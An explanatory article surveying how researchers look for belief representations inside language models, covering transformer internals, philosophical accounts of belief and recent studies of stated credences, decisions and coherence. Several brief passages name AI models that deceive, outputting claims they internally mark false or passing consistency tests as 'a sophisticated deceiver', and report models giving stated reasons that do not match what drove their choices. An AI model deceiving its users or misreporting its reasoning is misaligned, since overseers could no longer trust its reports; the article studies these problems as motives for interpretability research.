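# Identifying internal representations of beliefs in language models

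## What a language model computes and what a belief is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. People talk about these models as they talk about each other, saying that a model knows Canberra is the capital of Australia or thinks the user is a beginner. Researchers who study the internal representation of beliefs try to find out whether anything inside the model corresponds to these descriptions. They specify what a belief would have to do in a model, then search the numbers the model computes for a state that does it.

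The reasons for wanting to identify a model's beliefs are mostly practical. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) imagine models that interview job applicants and recommend whom to hire. The models would justify each recommendation, but the justification might have little to do with the computation that produced the recommendation. Someone who could read the model's beliefs could check the justification against them. They could also better predict the model's behaviour and notice when it outputs a claim that it internally marks as false. Many papers that propose ways to measure belief give this last use, detecting deception, as their motive.

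### One sentence through a transformer

These models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. When a transformer receives the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It might well split "Canberra" in two, but for simplicity we treat each of the six words as one token. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned for that token during training, and adds information about the token's position in the sentence.

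Each list now passes through a stack of layers. At every layer two components compute something and add the result to the list. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step in a form close to this:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the list for one token after layer ℓ. The attention component adds a(ℓ), and a small neural network called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds m(ℓ). Researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer.

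Attention moves information between tokens through many separate heads. Each head computes a query for the current token and a key for every token up to and including the current one. When a token's key strongly matches the query, the head gives that token a high attention score and carries information from it to the current token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention heads as routers between tokens, while the MLP works only within the current token's list of numbers, combining and refining what the heads have brought in.

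Attention heads cannot use information from later tokens. The activations at "Canberra" are therefore the same whatever words follow, and they cannot encode whether the sentence is true, because the sentence is still incomplete at that point. Only the activations at the last token can depend on the whole input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes the last position the natural place to look for any computation that does.

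The prediction also comes from the last position. After the final layer the model rescales that token's list (the LN below) and multiplies it by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix W, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W · LN(h(L)))

The models that Lombardo and colleagues studied have a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. If the text so far is "Canberra is the capital of", a good model gives "Australia" a high probability and "trombone" almost none.

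Researchers have partly traced how such a fact affects a model's prediction. For the prompt "The capital of France is", *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that MLPs in the early layers build a representation at the word "France", and that attention heads at the last word attend to "France" and raise the score of "Paris". *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two heads that carry the country's name to the last position. One of them could do part of the conversion from country to capital by itself, even when the researchers gave it only the country's raw embedding. So the fact seems to be spread over several components, with part of it stored in the weights of a single head.

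Researchers can record all of these numbers, change any of them and run the model again, whereas psychologists have no comparable access to the people they study. The model in the paper on language-switching triggers has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, so the six-token sentence about Canberra produces 6 × 32 × 4,096 = 786,432 numbers, counting only the state of each list at the end of each layer. Researchers can also record and change the weights, the much larger set of numbers that training fixes and that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Adding a chosen vector to the activations is called steering, and replacing activations with those from a different run is called activation patching. Both are used to see how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein add that the model starts every conversation in the same state with no memory of earlier prompts, so a researcher can repeat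 an experiment as often as they like.

An activation can contain information in a form that the model's output step would not pick up. Lombardo and colleagues trained a separate correction for each layer of eight models, which translates an intermediate activation into a prediction of the next token. With these corrections, the token that the model would end up predicting already ranked first after the first layer at about a fifth of positions in two of the largest models. When they applied the model's own unembedding matrix to the same activations without the corrections, they recovered almost nothing until the last phase, which on average takes up the final 21% of the layers. Anyone looking for beliefs therefore has to choose a layer and build a tool to read its activations.

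Next-token probabilities are estimates of what text comes next, so we can't treat them as the model's degrees of belief. After "Canberra is the capital of", some probability will go to "the", as in "the Commonwealth of Australia", which doesn't reflect doubt about Canberra. After "Sydney is the capital of", a good model should favour "New South Wales", which makes the sentence true.

Some sceptics go further and conclude that a system built to predict text cannot believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, and humans track the truth in at least some domains as a by-product. Similarly, a model may track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. This is a good reply, but it shows only that models could track the truth, and finding out whether they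 do requires examining their internals.

### Belief and the attitudes near it

A belief has a content, which philosophers call a proposition. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses, so "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and its German translation express the same one. Believing, hoping, doubting and merely supposing are different propositional attitudes that someone can take toward the same proposition.

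When we interpret an AI system, its attitude toward a content, such as belief or desire, matters as much as the content itself. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that represents a war. It makes an enormous difference whether the system believes that the war has broken out or has the war as a goal. Finding the concept "war" active inside the system would not show which attitude it has.

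What makes an attitude a belief, on the most common account, is what causes it and what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists four causal relations that philosophers have often regarded as typical:

1. Thinking about propositions one believes, from which P plainly follows, typically causes the belief that P.
2. Paying attention to something in good conditions typically causes the belief that it is as it appears, for example that a shirt is red.
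3. Believing that an action would bring about some result, together with wanting that result, typically causes the intention to act.
4. Believing that P, where conditions favour sincerity, typically leads to asserting that P.

The word "typically" matters in that list because each belief affects behaviour together with other beliefs and desires, so no single behaviour is enough to identify a belief. A person in Moscow in 1937 who believed that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to keep quiet about it. A person who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if they would rather stay dry.

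These explanations use desires as well as beliefs. Roughly, a system desires a result when it acts in ways that would bring the result about if its beliefs were true. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. Her walk makes sense only if she has both the belief and the desire.

Credence is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A bet is the usual way to measure it. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most $0.75 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is. A person may believe one proposition but not another in which they have higher credence. For example, someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999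 that it will lose and still regard the question as open. The same person can reasonably believe that their son is at school, even though their credence in that is lower.

Accepting a proposition means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. A scientist may accept a theory, stop testing it and build further research on it without believing it is literally true. Conversely, someone about to climb a ladder may believe it is stable but not accept this until they have checked, because a fall could injure them. Acceptance is more voluntary than belief and more closely tied to a particular task.

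Supposition is taking something to be so for the sake of reasoning. I may suppose that it is raining, infer that the match will be cancelled, and keep only the conclusion that *if* it rains the match will be cancelled. Supposing shares the first relation in the list with believing, since we draw consequences from both in the same way, but it does not normally lead to sincere assertion or to fetching an umbrella. A prompt that opens a story in which Sydney is the national capital can lead a language model to produce pages of text consistent with that, but the consistency alone doesn't show that the model has come to believe it.

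All of these attitudes can be either dispositional or occurrent. Most people believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep. This belief is dispositional, because the right question would bring it to mind. It is occurrent when the person is actually judging that Paris is the capital. In Chalmers's simple mapping onto neural networks, dispositional attitudes would lie in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations.

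Between prompts a model has no activations, so any beliefs it has then must be in its weights. A researcher who records activations while the model processes the Canberra sentence can at best observe an occurrent judgment, and needs a further inference to conclude that the model has a standing belief. Some standing beliefs may have no stored counterpart. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes, in some sense, that there are fewer than 9, fewer than 10, fewer than 11 and so on, and it would be strange if each of these were stored separately. The usual answer is that people hold such beliefs only implicitly, meaning that they can quickly derive them from something they have stored.

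### Role and realiser

The definitions above all describe a state by what it responds to and what it brings about, and leave open what it is made of. This approach, called functionalism, distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from a realiser, which is the thing that plays that role in a particular system.

A hard drive, for example, is defined by how it interacts with a computer, unlike a cube, which is defined by its shape. Certain signals put the drive into states that determine what it returns in response to later signals. It may be plastic or steel, and it may use magnetic tape or lasers. Anyone looking for the hard drive in an unfamiliar machine therefore has to know what a hard drive does, since the appearance of the parts isn't enough to identify it.

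The standard mental example is pain, which on a functionalist view is the state that tissue damage tends to cause and that tends to cause distress, withdrawal and later avoidance. In humans, a particular pattern of nerve cells may play that role. Something else might play it in another animal, or in a Martian with no nerve cells, and both could still be in pain. For the same reason, a functionalist will not rule out that a language model has beliefs merely because it is built of matrices.

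The first two relations in the list above concern what produces a belief, and the last two concern what the belief produces; together they make up its role. Theories of mental content divide along similar lines. According to Chalmers, some hold that a state represents whatever it carries information about, and others that it represents whatever its use in further processing and behaviour is directed at. Many philosophers now think that an adequate theory needs both information and use, because theories based on information handle abstract concepts such as democracy poorly, and a state's use often fits several interpretations.

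### Interpreting a stranger

Philosophers studied how to work out what a system believes long before language models existed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts W. V. O. Quine's version of the problem, in which a translator meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". "Lo, a rabbit" seems a reasonable translation, but "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" fits just as well on this and every later occasion, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one.

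Quine's student Donald Davidson turned this into a problem about belief. Whether a stranger holds a sentence true depends on both what the sentence means and what the stranger believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the stranger is mostly consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and uses that assumption to work out meanings and beliefs together from behaviour alone.

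The philosopher David Lewis gave the interpreter far more information. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) calls the stranger Karl and asks how to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean, given "the facts about Karl as a physical system". These facts cover every particle in Karl's body, his whole history, and what he would have done in other circumstances.

Six principles connect the two. Karl's beliefs should be the ones he ought to have given his evidence, and his desires should be intelligible (charity). His beliefs and desires should together give him good reasons for what he does (rationalization). His speech should fit a convention of truthfulness among the people he talks to. The meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite set of rules. His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, and they should be the same whether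 stated in his language or in ours.

Under Lewis's principle of charity, the interpreter should ascribe to Karl the errors that the interpreter would have made with Karl's evidence and training, rather than simply presume that Karl is right. If we apply this principle to language models, we should probably say that a model trained on text full of some popular mistake believes the mistake.

Lewis regarded Davidson's problem as one part of his own, and he doubted that language was the right place to start. He preferred to work out Karl's attitudes first, from all of his behaviour and his life history, and then the meanings of his words. That order is hard to follow with a language model, since nearly all of its behaviour consists of producing text. Lewis also disagreed with Davidson's view that rival interpretations might be equally good, with no fact to decide between them. He allowed that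 some questions might remain unsettled where the principles conflict, but if anyone proved that two different interpretations of Karl's attitudes both fitted perfectly, he would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and he said outright that he was not asking how anybody could discover the mental facts. Chalmers proposes a version of the project that people might carry out, which he calls propositional interpretability. It starts from the computational facts: structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, with facts about the environment where they matter. Nearly all of this is available for an artificial network. He calls the central challenge thought logging, which means building a system that lists another system's attitudes as they come and go. His sample log for a chess program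 records the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. An entry for the sentence about Canberra might record a credence of 0.98, at the sixth token, that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

Researchers can currently produce such a log only for small sets of propositions chosen in advance, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. A complete log may be impossible even in principle, because a system that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. The log would therefore have to be limited to occurrent judgments or the most important attitudes. Many philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, so that "water" would mean something else on a planet where another liquid filled the oceans. If they are right, activations alone will not always determine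 what a model's belief is about. Chalmers suggests supplying the missing facts about the environment, or settling for a description like "the clear liquid around here".

For those who object that a machine has no mind and so can't have beliefs, he offers a broader notion, the generalised propositional attitude. Even a thermostat has these, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This is a sensible way to avoid an argument that could otherwise go on forever. But a thermostat meets the definition so easily that finding such attitudes in a language model would be almost no evidence of whether the model is honest.

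### The search in general form

Among the physical facts about Karl, Lewis included the fact that there are states of him, of whatever kind, "that realize such-and-such patterns of causal relations". The search for beliefs in language models has the same form. For a proposition P, the claim to test is something like this:

*There is a state x in the system such that evidence for P tends to bring x about, and x, combined with a goal, tends to bring about outputs that would serve the goal if P were true.*

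The first step is to write that sentence out properly for one specific type of belief. The second is to look for x, which in a transformer could be a direction in a layer's activation space, a pattern spread over several tokens, or the combined activity of several components.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, works through a simpler case, in which the role is that of a representation in general. He starts with a requirement of information. A state R must tell something about the feature z that it represents, which means that the mutual information of the two must be above zero:

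I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

H(R) is the entropy of R, which measures how widely probability is spread over R's possible states. H(R | z) is the entropy that remains once z is known. Smoke and fire share information in this sense because learning about one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Carrying information is common, so Yetman adds three conditions about use. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable behaviour toward z that still works when circumstances change a little, and R must play a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. For example, someone who navigates with a map of Toronto is using it as a map, unlike someone who mops up milk with it. The map also carries information about the ink that the printing works had in stock, but that information plays no part in navigation, so the map does not represent the ink.

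These requirements call for different experiments. To test for information, a researcher records activations for many true and false sentences and trains a separate small model, called a probe, to tell the two kinds apart. To test for use, the researcher changes the activations and checks whether the output changes. Passing both tests would not show that a state is a belief. Yetman takes no position on whether language models believe anything, and a state that registered only whether a sentence mentions a capital city could meet all his conditions. A belief-like state must meet stricter conditions, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

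Some philosophers would object to looking for beliefs inside a model at all. Dispositionalists hold that belief is just a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, so it requires no particular internal state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan and behaves in every way like his neighbours. It seems natural to say that he believes tax returns are due on April 15, though nobody knows what goes on in his head. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. They look for them in language models anyway, because the behavioural evidence is thin and the models' internals are so easy to examine. That seems reasonable. Finding a state that fills the role of a belief well is good evidence of belief on most accounts, but if a search finds no such state, a dispositionalist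 can still say that the model has the belief.

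## Fixing the belief to look for from behaviour

Before searching a model for a belief, a researcher has to decide which belief to look for. Suppose a language model reads a patient's details and recommends a test for chronic kidney disease. The description "the model thinks the patient could be ill" is too vague to search for, because it doesn't specify the kind of belief, the proposition, or the bearer (whatever is supposed to hold the belief).

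It matters whether the search is for a yes-or-no belief or a credence, because a doctor can sensibly recommend a test for someone they believe to be healthy. If the test is cheap and the disease is dangerous, a credence of 0.1 that the patient is ill may be enough to justify testing. A search for a yes-or-no belief that the patient is ill could therefore miss the state that led to the recommendation. For a settled fact such as the capital of Australia, looking for a yes-or-no belief would probably be enough.

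The researcher also has to separate the proposition from the action it supports. A model would often give similar answers to "this patient has chronic kidney disease" and "this patient should have the test", but the second also depends on what the test costs and how bad it would be to miss the disease. An internal state that tracked the second would mix belief with preference.

A belief could belong to the trained model, a single conversation or a persona that the model adopts, and the choice affects what counts as a contradiction. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models related forecasting questions, both in separate chats and together in one chat. Contradictory answers across separate chats count against a belief held by the trained model, but each conversation might still have consistent beliefs of its own.

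### Four conditions on a candidate

Herrmann and Levinstein apply their four conditions to an internal representation together with a method for reading it, such as a probe. This pair can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets all four, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

The accuracy condition requires the readings to be reasonably accurate on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs so well. If the candidate is a yes-or-no belief, many of the readings should be true. If it is a credence, the readings should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring probabilities that rewards honest ones. A probe would meet the condition if it marked "Paris is the capital of France" true and "Penguins can fly" false, and was right about most similar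 statements. Azaria and Mitchell's probes seemed to meet it, with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, which would have been closer to David Lewis's principle of charity. They chose accuracy because it is much easier to test. But if a model has learned to believe a popular mistake, a correct reading of that belief will be marked wrong. Requiring accuracy also restricts the test to settled questions. This excludes claims such as "humans have free will" or "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although we often want to know a model's opinion on them.

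Coherence requires the readings to be both consistent and rich. Credences are consistent if they roughly obey the laws of probability and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. Richness means that a method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" also works for the two joined by "and". Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring coherence: theories of rational belief require it, a measurement should not change with the wording, and without it we couldn't say what the model's view of the world is. A candidate that gives 0.7 to a sentence and 0.3 to its negation passes this part of the test, and one that gives 0.9 to both fails. Coherence can be checked even when nobody knows the answer. For example, we don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences for even and odd should still add up to 1.

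Uniformity requires the same representation, read in the same way, to work across different subjects. A direction in activation space that meant "true" for sentences about cities and "false" for sentences about numbers would fail, because it would have to be read in two ways. A uniform representation would let researchers train a probe on questions they can answer and then use it on questions they can't. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for positive and negated sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity and allow that better methods may find a more complicated representation that still works everywhere.

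The use criterion requires the model to tend to use the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, when it determines what to output. Beliefs guide action, so a representation that guided nothing would not be a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone leaving the house in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If a researcher then pushed the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence of use. An edit that never changed any answer would be evidence against it. The test is harder in practice because its results depend on the model's goals. A deceptive model also does better with true beliefs, but its answers will look quite different from an honest model's.

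Uniformity applies only to the model's internal representations. The other three criteria can also be tested in its behaviour, by checking whether its answers are true, whether they are consistent with each other, and whether its decisions follow from what it says it believes. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about a belief before they look for the internal state that represents it.

### Bets, payments and decisions

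Bets, like the one on whether the restaurant is open, are one way to measure a person's credence. Another is to ask the person to announce a credence x in P and pay them by the Brier score:

payment = 1 − (1 − x)² if P is true, and 1 − x² if P is false

Someone whose real credence is 0.7 expects to earn $0.79 if they announce 0.7 and $0.70 if they announce 1. The rule is strictly proper because announcing one's real credence has a higher expected payoff than any other announcement.

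Herrmann and Levinstein thought that neither method would work on a language model. We can promise a model money, but it can't receive any, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. They also doubted that models had preferences, and thought that models did too little besides producing text for anyone to infer stable beliefs from their behaviour alone. The last point is now somewhat dated, since models write and run code and help design experiments, but the objection about payment still holds.

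Later attempts to infer beliefs from bets ran into the problem that bets also depend on what a model values. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which models bet an invented currency, LLMCoin, but reports that very little was done to convince them that the currency mattered. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes experiments in which models' bets and other actions frequently contradicted the confidence they stated when asked separately. Such contradictions are hard to interpret, because the stated confidence might be wrong or the model might be averse to gambling. Telling the model what to value may not resolve this, because research summarised in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies.

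Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way around this without assuming anything about the model's preferences. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They then tested two conditions that should hold for any agent that has the credence it states and acts on it at least roughly rationally.

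The first test is whether the stated probability includes all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 0.3 probability of having a disease but diagnoses it in only twenty of them, and those twenty turn out to be ill more often than the rest. The diagnoses must then reflect information about the patients that is missing from the stated probability. To pass the test, the action a (the diagnosis) and the true state θ (whether the patient is ill) should be independent given the stated probability p.

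The other test is whether decisions move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. Let q_a(p) be the chance that the model takes action a when it states p, and let d_a be how much better that action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. Then for any two stated probabilities p < p′:

Σ q_a(p) · d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) · d_a

The researchers don't know the values d_a, so they check whether any values would satisfy the inequality. They also proved that the two tests are complete, in the sense that if a model passes both, some roughly rational agent with exactly the stated beliefs would behave the same way. Showing from these data that the model doesn't act on its stated beliefs would then require further assumptions about its preferences.

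All 16 combinations of four medical tasks and four model settings failed the independence test, though often by a small margin. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability improved predictions of the disease by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and about 15% for the much smaller Llama 4 Scout. On the test of direction, nine combinations clearly passed and only one clearly failed. So the stated probabilities were incomplete but informative, especially for the stronger models.

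Yamin and colleagues also tried a scoring rule, telling the models that they would be judged by squared error, the measure behind the Brier score. For all but Llama, the answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers simply repeated the question. This could mean either that the models were already giving their honest estimate or that the promised score gave them no incentive to do so. Yamin and colleagues accept that a sophisticated deceiver could pass all their tests.

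### One number behind sixteen answers

Yamin and colleagues took the model's stated probability as the candidate belief and tested it against the model's decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead treat the belief as a hidden number that every answer, including the stated probability, reflects imperfectly. If a model behaves as though it has a belief about a case, one number should be enough to predict how it answers many different questions about that case.

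They chose three domains and took 500 cases from each:

- In the medical domain, the model sees a profile from a US health survey and has to judge whether the person has chronic kidney disease.
- In the social domain, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and has to judge one player.
- In the scientific domain, it reads about a survey experiment and has to judge whether the average outcome was higher under one condition than under the other.

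The unknown in each case has two possible values, which Smolin and Wilder write as y = 1 and y = 0. They asked 16 questions about every case. Three asked for a probability, given as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for decisions under stated conditions, in three framings with four versions each. The prompt set a threshold ("screen if the probability is at least 20%"), stated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or offered a bet.

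An agent that only cared about expected value would decide the same way under all three framings. A bet that wins r points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't has a positive expected value when the event's probability is above 1/(r + 1). With r = 4 the threshold is 20%, which is also the threshold if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. The study used thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

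The hidden number for a case is z, between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder assume that once z is fixed, the 16 answers are independent of each other, so that anything they have in common must come through z. They also assume that when the model states a probability as a number, the number varies around an average of z. This puts z on the scale of a credence. For yes-or-no decisions they use the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

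logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a decision with threshold t, the chance that the model acts is then given by:

logit Pr(act) = a + b[logit(z) − logit(t)]

Here b is how sharply the model's decisions respond to the gap between z and the threshold, and a is any general lean towards acting or not acting. In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder fit a separate a and b for each question and omit t. They use the version above, with one a and one b for all three framings, to predict answers to kinds of question left out of the fitting.

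In an invented case from Werewolf, z = 0.8, a = 0 and b = 3. If the instruction is to vote a player out when the probability that they are a werewolf is at least 2/3, the logit of z is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and the logit of the threshold is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The difference is 0.69, and multiplying it by 3 gives 2.08, which corresponds to a chance of acting of about 0.89. If the threshold is 0.9 instead, its logit is 2.20, the difference is −0.81 and the chance of acting is about 0.08. A perfectly consistent agent would always vote the player out in the first situation and never in the second, and a larger b would bring the model closer to that. If a were below zero, the model would need a credence higher than the threshold before it was more likely than not to act.

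Smolin and Wilder had to keep these formulas simple. If they had allowed any relationship between z and the answers, the digits of a single number could have encoded all 16 answers separately, and that number would have fit any behaviour without resembling a belief. Wilder argues more generally in a blog post that people can explain any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences, so the attribution is useful only if it comes with an account of how a rational agent with those beliefs would act.

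They fitted the formulas to about two thirds of the cases and tested them on a fifth. For each test case they estimated z from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They measured success partly by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, so guessing would score 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for between 60% and 90% of the variation in the answers. Weak models such as Gemma 3 4B did much worse, and their decisions tended to follow z only loosely.

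In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two framings and predicted answers in the third, did the same with domains, or held out a framing and a domain at once. AUROC stayed close to 1 for the most capable models, but for weaker models these predictions were considerably less accurate than the ordinary ones. These predictions are the most impressive result in the study, because a formula fitted to answers about kidney patients and social science experiments cannot depend on quirks in how a model plays Werewolf.

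Smolin and Wilder also tested two more complicated accounts. One gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and the other let the answers depend on z along a flexible curve. Neither noticeably improved the predictions in any of the 27 combinations of nine models and three domains. The predictions could easily have improved, for instance if models had one estimate of the risk and a separate degree of caution that varied from patient to patient.

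For the best models, asking for a probability was a good measurement. That one answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the others. In weaker models, the stated probability was a poorer guide and the framing mattered more. These models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. A model that states 60% and then rejects a bet at 2:1 odds may therefore still have something like a credence, which it converts into bets and statements on different scales. Or it may have no stable credence. Checking whether it still accepts more bets as z rises can distinguish the two.

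This largely answers Herrmann and Levinstein's doubts about behaviour. They were right to object to payment, but the method doesn't depend on it. It requires only that a model's answers to differently worded questions predict each other as they would if the model held a belief. The evidence is still narrow, because every question concerned a single unknown with two possible values and the decision had no consequences.

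### The model or the conversation

The 16 answers about each case came from separate prompts with instructions to reason before answering. Models generate their reasoning partly at random, so two conversations about the same patient can diverge. Smolin and Wilder used this variation to ask whether a belief belongs to the trained model or to one conversation.

They tested two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about the unknown, without asking it to commit to a number. They then had it continue each piece five times, asking for a probability each time. This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per model and domain. If the belief came entirely from the trained model, answers that continued the same piece of reasoning would be no more alike than answers that continued different pieces for the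 same case.

Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were more alike. Typically, about half of the variation among answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning the model had started with. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder had the model write 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked it all 16 questions after each one. They could then estimate z from some of the answers that followed one piece of reasoning and predict the rest. This generally worked better than using an estimate from a different piece of reasoning, sometimes by a lot, though those estimates usually still predicted the answers to some extent.

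So the trained model seems to roughly determine the credence, and the conversation adjusts it. A reading of the activations taken before the model reasons may therefore differ from the credence it acts on afterwards. This shift doesn't show that the conversation is the true bearer of the belief, because a person's beliefs also shift while they think and we don't conclude that a new person has appeared. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable beliefs should be over time. It is harder to say what to do when several bearers are equally plausible, and the same problem arises again when no single state fits the definition.

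### Reasons that don't match and probabilities that don't add up

A model may estimate a risk well but still judge poorly what produced its decision. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models pairs of options to choose between. In one theme the options were drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the goal was the best outcome for patients after five years. The model had to pick a drug and name the attribute that mattered most.

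Freedman and Toni then worked out from the choices which attribute seemed to matter most. For each model and theme they fitted this formula to the choices on 400 problems:

logit Pr(choose A) = β₀ + Σ β_f · d_f

Here d_f is how many levels option A is above option B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight the model seems to give that attribute, judging by its choices. The attribute with the largest β_f · d_f in favour of the predicted choice counts as the driver of the decision. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, the contributions are 1.5 and 2, so safety counts as the driver even though efficacy has the greater weight.

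The formula predicted 80.4% of choices on problems left out of the fitting. The attribute the model named matched the driver 61.0% of the time. This is only moderately good, because picking one of the four attributes at random would match 25% of the time, and picking at random among those that favour the chosen option would do better than that. The match rate varied from 37% for GPT-5-nano in one setting to 85% for GPT-5-mini in another.

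Mismatches were more common when the two largest contributions were nearly equal. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42% of those cases, compared with 11% when one attribute's contribution was much larger. The models also did not name attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

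The driver is inferred from a simple formula, so Freedman and Toni checked it by changing the prompts. In 314 cases where the named attribute and the driver disagreed, removing the driver from the prompt changed the model's choice 59% of the time, and removing the named attribute changed it 36% of the time. This suggests that in such cases the formula is right about what drove the choice more often than the model. They conclude that models have "superficial beliefs", a term based on a philosophical view that belief depends on patterns in outward behaviour. The models act as though they had stable priorities but can only partly report them.

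This fits with Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities were good measurements. A model could be good at estimating a patient's chance of kidney disease but bad at saying which attribute mattered most, because the latter is a question about its own processing. Freedman and Toni also used smaller models, which may account for some of the difference. Either way, a researcher should be wary of using the reason a model gives to choose which belief to look for.

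Models do worse on tests of probabilistic coherence than on tests of decisions. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence as the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's stated probabilities. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on various stocks, with each question in its own session. One model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. Someone who bought a third of a $1 ticket on each of the first two and sold a third of a ticket on the combined event would gain about $0.011 whatever happened.

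The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, even though the models' forecasts were about equally accurate, with Brier scores (here the average squared error) between 0.197 and 0.216. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar note that incoherence is a property of the responses, which may not correspond to what the model believes. The more coherent models also tended to be slightly more accurate, but a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

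Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) offer a broader set of tests, called CoherenceBench, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. In one test, they ask a model a two-step question, such as who the husband of a certain film's director is. They also ask the second step alone, naming the correct director. This shorter question should be easier, so the model should be at least as confident in its answer. They had a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters answer each question 16 times and measured its confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. By this measure, the model was less confident about the easier question 31% of the time.

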